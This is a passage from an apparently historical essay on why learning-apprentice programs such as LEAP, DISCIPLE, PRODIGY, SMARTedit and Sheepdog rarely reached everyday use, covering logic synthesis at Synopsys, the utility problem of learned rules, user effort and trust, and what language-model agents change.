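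Asking the expert helps less here than in the kitchen. People know where their glasses go, so the instructor could easily reject GPT-3's bad suggestions. An expert asked about a past choice may accept a reason they did not have, as DISCIPLE's expert could, especially if it is well written. Having experts record their reasons before they see the model's would be safer. Researchers could also ask the model to justify an option the expert had rejected, then see whether other experts could tell which justification was for the expert's actual choice. If they could not, a convincing reason would be no evidence that the model had understood the expert.

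## Why few learning apprentices reached daily use

A learning apprentice gets its examples from people doing their jobs with it, so a program without regular users has little to learn from. Most apprentices never had regular users. The table shows how close some of the main programs seem to have come to everyday use.

| Program | Users | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| VEXED, without LEAP (1987) | about ten student teams | one homework assignment |
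| LEAP (1985–1993) | none reported outside the research group | – |
| ODYSSEUS (1980s) | one physician in the main test | solved two cases for it to learn from |
| CAP (from 1991) | one secretary | managed a professor's real meetings |
| DISCIPLE (from 2001) | Army War College classes | course work |
| SMARTedit (from 2001) | researchers and test users | trial editing tasks |
| FlashFill (from 2013) | Excel users | ordinary spreadsheet work |

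LEAP does not seem to have been used in the classroom, although VEXED was. Nobody seems to have published a trial of LEAP with students or working designers, and the experiment Mahadevan reported in 1993 compared LEAP's rules with hand-written ones.

CAP and FlashFill, the two programs that people used for everyday work, both worked without a theory to explain the user's actions. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they are a reason to check first whether relying on such a theory kept other programs from daily use.

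### The work that came before the first rule

An apprentice saves effort only if writing its theory and supervising its learning take less time than writing the rules by hand. With DISCIPLE, people could produce the rules themselves quickly. At the War College in 2003, teams of two or three produced about 3.5 rules an hour. At that rate, a team could have produced 3,500 rules, as many as R1 had, in 1,000 hours, which is less than two person-years, compared with more than 50 person-years for R1.

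This comparison is unfair to R1 because R1's total covers everything that went into a working product, while the War College figure leaves out the ontology and the general model of expert reasoning, which knowledge engineers had to prepare first. That preparation remained the bottleneck, so the fast rate helped little.

LEAP also depended on preparation. Before it could relearn part of a rule base, the Rutgers group had to build a theory of how circuits work, a program to check circuits, and VEXED. A similar apprentice for another field would have needed a new theory.

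In most fields, it was not possible to write a strong enough domain theory. In *Book Review*, a discussion of Steven Minton's book on PRODIGY, Zito-Wolf (1991) called the demand for a complete and correct theory "untenable" in fields with partial knowledge and unpredictable events. This requirement rules out a lot of expert work, though DISCIPLE and ODYSSEUS were both designed to work with weaker theories.

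Circuit design did have a strong theory, but a program that can prove a circuit is correct can also search for correct circuits without a designer's example. Dietterich pointed out that a program could have derived LEAP's three-NOR rule this way. The designer's drawing only directed LEAP towards a circuit that somebody was likely to need, which was useful as long as designers were better than programs at finding good circuits.

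### Logic synthesis

Learning apprentices did not keep their advantage for long. A logic synthesis program takes a description of what a circuit should do and works out which gates to use and how to connect them. In the early 1980s, engineers had to enter the gates and connections by hand in a schematic editor, which Electronic Design's *Technology X* describes as "tedious, painful, and error-prone work".

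A group at General Electric under Aart de Geus began automating this step around 1982 or 1983. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Aart de Geus* (2009), de Geus recalls that their program, SOCRATES, started with rules from designers who sat in the next row of cubicles. A designer would look at one of the program's circuits, point to a group of gates and say what should replace them. The team then encoded the replacement as a rule. The rules held much the same knowledge that LEAP collected, but people did the generalizing.

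SOCRATES then chose and applied the rules itself, whereas VEXED left each choice to its user. With SOCRATES, an engineer could write down a function and have a circuit about 20 minutes later, usually with fewer gates than a person would have used. LEAP's best-known example has three gates, and de Geus thought people were very good at designing circuits with three or four, struggled with 30 and had no chance with 300.

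Around 1986, the group took SOCRATES to the Design Automation Conference, the industry's trade show. According to de Geus, they brought a home-made poster offering $50 to anyone who could beat the program at implementing a set of Boolean equations. General Electric was getting out of the chip business, and the group left to form the company that became Synopsys. EDACafe (2013) and SemiWiki date its founding to 1986.

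Late in 1987 or early in 1988, Synopsys tried SOCRATES on a circuit that engineers at Sun, a computer maker, had already designed. Within minutes, SOCRATES produced a version 30% smaller and 30% faster. The engineers spent two or three weeks checking the result before they believed it. Synopsys followed with a commercial product, Design Compiler. EDACafe dates Synopsys's conference debut to 1988. De Geus recalled the debut as being in the middle of 1987, but also said it came 18 months after he left General Electric, which fits 1988 better.

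SemiWiki credits Design Compiler with moving chip design from schematics to languages, so that designers describe a circuit as text and the program chooses the gates. By 2009, de Geus was claiming that Synopsys software handled 98% of the world's circuits. That figure comes from a founder of the company, but there is little doubt that synthesis had become the normal way to design digital logic.

By the time LEAP's last major paper appeared in 1993, a commercial product was already doing the task that LEAP was learning to assist with, which probably ended any chance of LEAP being used in industry. This doesn't explain why LEAP had no users before then, and it doesn't apply to ODYSSEUS or DISCIPLE, because no such product took over medical diagnosis or military planning.

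Trimeter, a rival of Synopsys that also sold a rule-based synthesis program, came closer to LEAP's plan by inviting customers to add their own rules. De Geus says that the first few additions improved the results and the next one made them worse, because the rules interacted. Customers could not write good rules, the program became very hard to maintain, and Trimeter was eventually sold. This is a competitor's recollection from 20 years later, but de Geus describes the same trouble with the early rules in SOCRATES. LEAP's proofs would have kept incorrect circuits out of such a program, but correct rules could still have interacted in ways that made the results worse.

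### When learning makes a program slower

Learned rules can also slow a program down, because it has to test whether each one applies. In *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, Minton (1988) argued that a rule is useful only if applying it saves more time than testing it takes. Researchers call this the utility problem. Suppose a rule applies to one problem in 50 and saves two seconds when it does, and testing it takes a tenth of a second per problem. Over 50 problems, the rule saves two seconds, but testing it takes five.

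Testing a rule can be harder than solving the original problem. Dietterich's example is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which an ordinary method does quickly. A program that stores each path it finds as a rule has to search each new network for the shape of every stored path, and no known method does that quickly in general.

Minton had PRODIGY estimate how much time each rule used and saved, and discard the rules that used more than they saved. Zito-Wolf reports that it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those, it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. That was close to the speed-up from hand-written rules. But Minton had arranged the training problems from easy to hard, because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple ones, and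 an expert's work doesn't arrive in that order.

The estimates could also be badly wrong. Gratch and DeJong (*COMPOSER*, 1992) found that PRODIGY's method could produce a planner up to ten times slower than the original. They attributed this to two shortcuts in PRODIGY, which used a single example to estimate what a rule saved and assumed that rules did not affect one another.

An invented example shows how the second shortcut does harm. Half of all problems lead the planner into a dead end that wastes two seconds. Two rules can each detect the dead end, and each takes 0.6 seconds to test on every problem.

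| Rules in use | Average saving | Testing cost | Net gain per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule alone | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Both rules | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | −0.2 s |

A program that credits each rule with the full saving will keep both, and it will be slower than if it had learned nothing.

COMPOSER, Gratch and DeJong's own program, first ran candidate rules without acting on them, recorded what each would have saved, and adopted a rule only when there was strong statistical evidence that it helped. It did better than the other methods in all three of their test domains, in one case by adopting no rules. A competing method with stricter statistical guarantees accepted no rules within 100 training problems, a number that an expert might need months to supply.

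The well-documented utility problem probably isn't why few learning apprentices reached daily use. PRODIGY tested its rules at every decision in a long search, whereas VEXED tested its rules only once per design step.

### What users paid and what they got

Users must first spend time teaching the program, and they recover that time only later, if at all. Suppose a task takes two minutes by hand and ten minutes to teach, and checking the program's work takes 30 seconds each time. The user recovers the teaching time on the seventh repetition, or on the fourteenth if the program gets one case wrong and needs another ten minutes of teaching.

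*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) gives the most direct account of how users reacted to this trade-off. Tessa Lau, who had helped build SMARTedit and two later programs at IBM, wrote that no programming-by-demonstration technology had yet been widely adopted. Her 2009 article in *AI Magazine*, *Why Programming-By-Demonstration Systems Fail*, brought the diagnosis to a wider audience.

SMARTedit started as a separate text editor, and people did not think a quick edit was worth switching programs for. Developers later rebuilt it inside a word processor based on OpenOffice, but never released the feature. Feedback during that work suggested that usability was the main barrier. CoScripter, which recorded web browser tasks as scripts that people could share, had a similar problem. Several users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task.

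Mistakes were also hard to correct. SMARTedit kept only the programs that agreed with every example, so one slip during a demonstration could leave none. It then made no predictions, and the user had to start again. Users could see some of its guesses, such as "set the font size to 12", and wanted to change the number themselves, but they could only give more examples. Lau's third program, Sheepdog, learned to repair the settings of Windows computers from recordings of experts. To correct it, someone had to record another repair and retrain it.

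Sheepdog's users were system administrators, and they could not inspect what it had learned. It stored a procedure as a statistical model, so they had to run the procedure to find out what it would do. They worried about sending a client a procedure that might wipe the hard disk. Lau notes that even 99% accuracy would not reassure people if the other 1% could be destructive. McDaniel, who also worked on programming by demonstration, called machine learning "temperamental, unreliable, and, to the untrained user, mysterious".

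Lau tried to do better with CoScripter, which showed each script as a list of steps in near-ordinary English. Users could edit the text to change what the script did. This helped with trust, but if CoScripter misinterpreted a step halfway through, it could continue incorrectly and then report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice.

Lau's evidence comes from user studies and informal feedback on three programs, and none of it tests the same learning method with a better interface. FlashFill, which came out a few years later, gives the diagnosis some support because it avoided most of these problems. It was built into Excel, often needed only one example, and showed its results in the column where the user was working. But it also had an easier job than Sheepdog, and a mistake such as a wrong city name is much less alarming than an erased disk.

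User effort is a weaker explanation for LEAP, because designers were already drawing circuits by hand and giving it an example took no extra work. CAP also took little effort to teach, which may be why one office kept using it. Experts had to put far more effort into teaching DISCIPLE.

### Other ways to learn, and other reasons to build a prototype

Organizations could also use statistical learning to get around the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Dietterich's review reports that several commercial tools for building expert systems already included programs that learned rules from examples. In a few laboratory studies, such rules had matched or outperformed rules obtained by interviewing experts. A company with good records of past cases could try this without writing a theory or watching anyone work.

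Some of the researchers also moved from proofs to statistics. Mitchell did so within about six years, between LEAP and CAP. This shift helps explain why so few people were left to fix the apprentices' problems. It explains the problems themselves less well, because they were visible while explanation-based learning was still popular.

One could also object that these programs did not fail, because their builders never intended to ship them. This is largely true of PRODIGY, which *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) describes as a testbed for studying how learning affects planning. Its first planner was deliberately simple. PRODIGY succeeded as a testbed, since its researchers found the utility problem through measurements that a less careful project would not have made. Mahadevan likewise presented the 1993 work on LEAP as a feasibility study.

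The objection doesn't apply in every case. Mitchell and colleagues proposed apprentices to solve a practical problem and imagined a thousand designers using one. DISCIPLE's sponsors wanted officers to build their own agents, and SMARTedit nearly became part of a product.

Some of the ideas reached products that were not learning apprentices. FlashFill generalizes from a user's example, as SMARTedit did. Design Compiler grew out of a program that reused designers' corrections. Neither product required users to supervise a growing set of rules, the part of the apprentice idea that was not widely adopted.

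### What language models change

For office work, language models have largely removed the need to write a theory first. In *Work2Skill* (2026), an agent turns a recording into a reusable skill without anyone defining the objects and actions beforehand. Models have also made it easier to see and correct what a program has learned. Lau's users wanted descriptions such as "delete all hyperlinks" instead of a series of low-level commands, but generating such descriptions was then an open problem for learning programs. *UI-Mate* (2026) and *ALLOY* (2025) both give people a readable version that they can edit. Interruptions are also less of a problem. An unexpected instant message could derail early versions of Sheepdog, while an agent that looks at the screen before each step can close the message and continue.

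Trust is harder to judge. CoScripter ran the same text that users read, so reading a script gave them a fair idea of what it would do. A model has to interpret an agent's skill on every run, and may do so differently on a screen it has not seen before, so reading the skill is a weaker check. Someone still has to notice when the agent reports success on a task it got wrong, and if that means checking every run, the user may save little time.

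The agent also still depends on what the expert happened to show it. It can learn little about exceptions from recordings in which everything goes to plan, such as those in *LegacyWorld* (2026), yet exceptions are often the reason for employing an expert.
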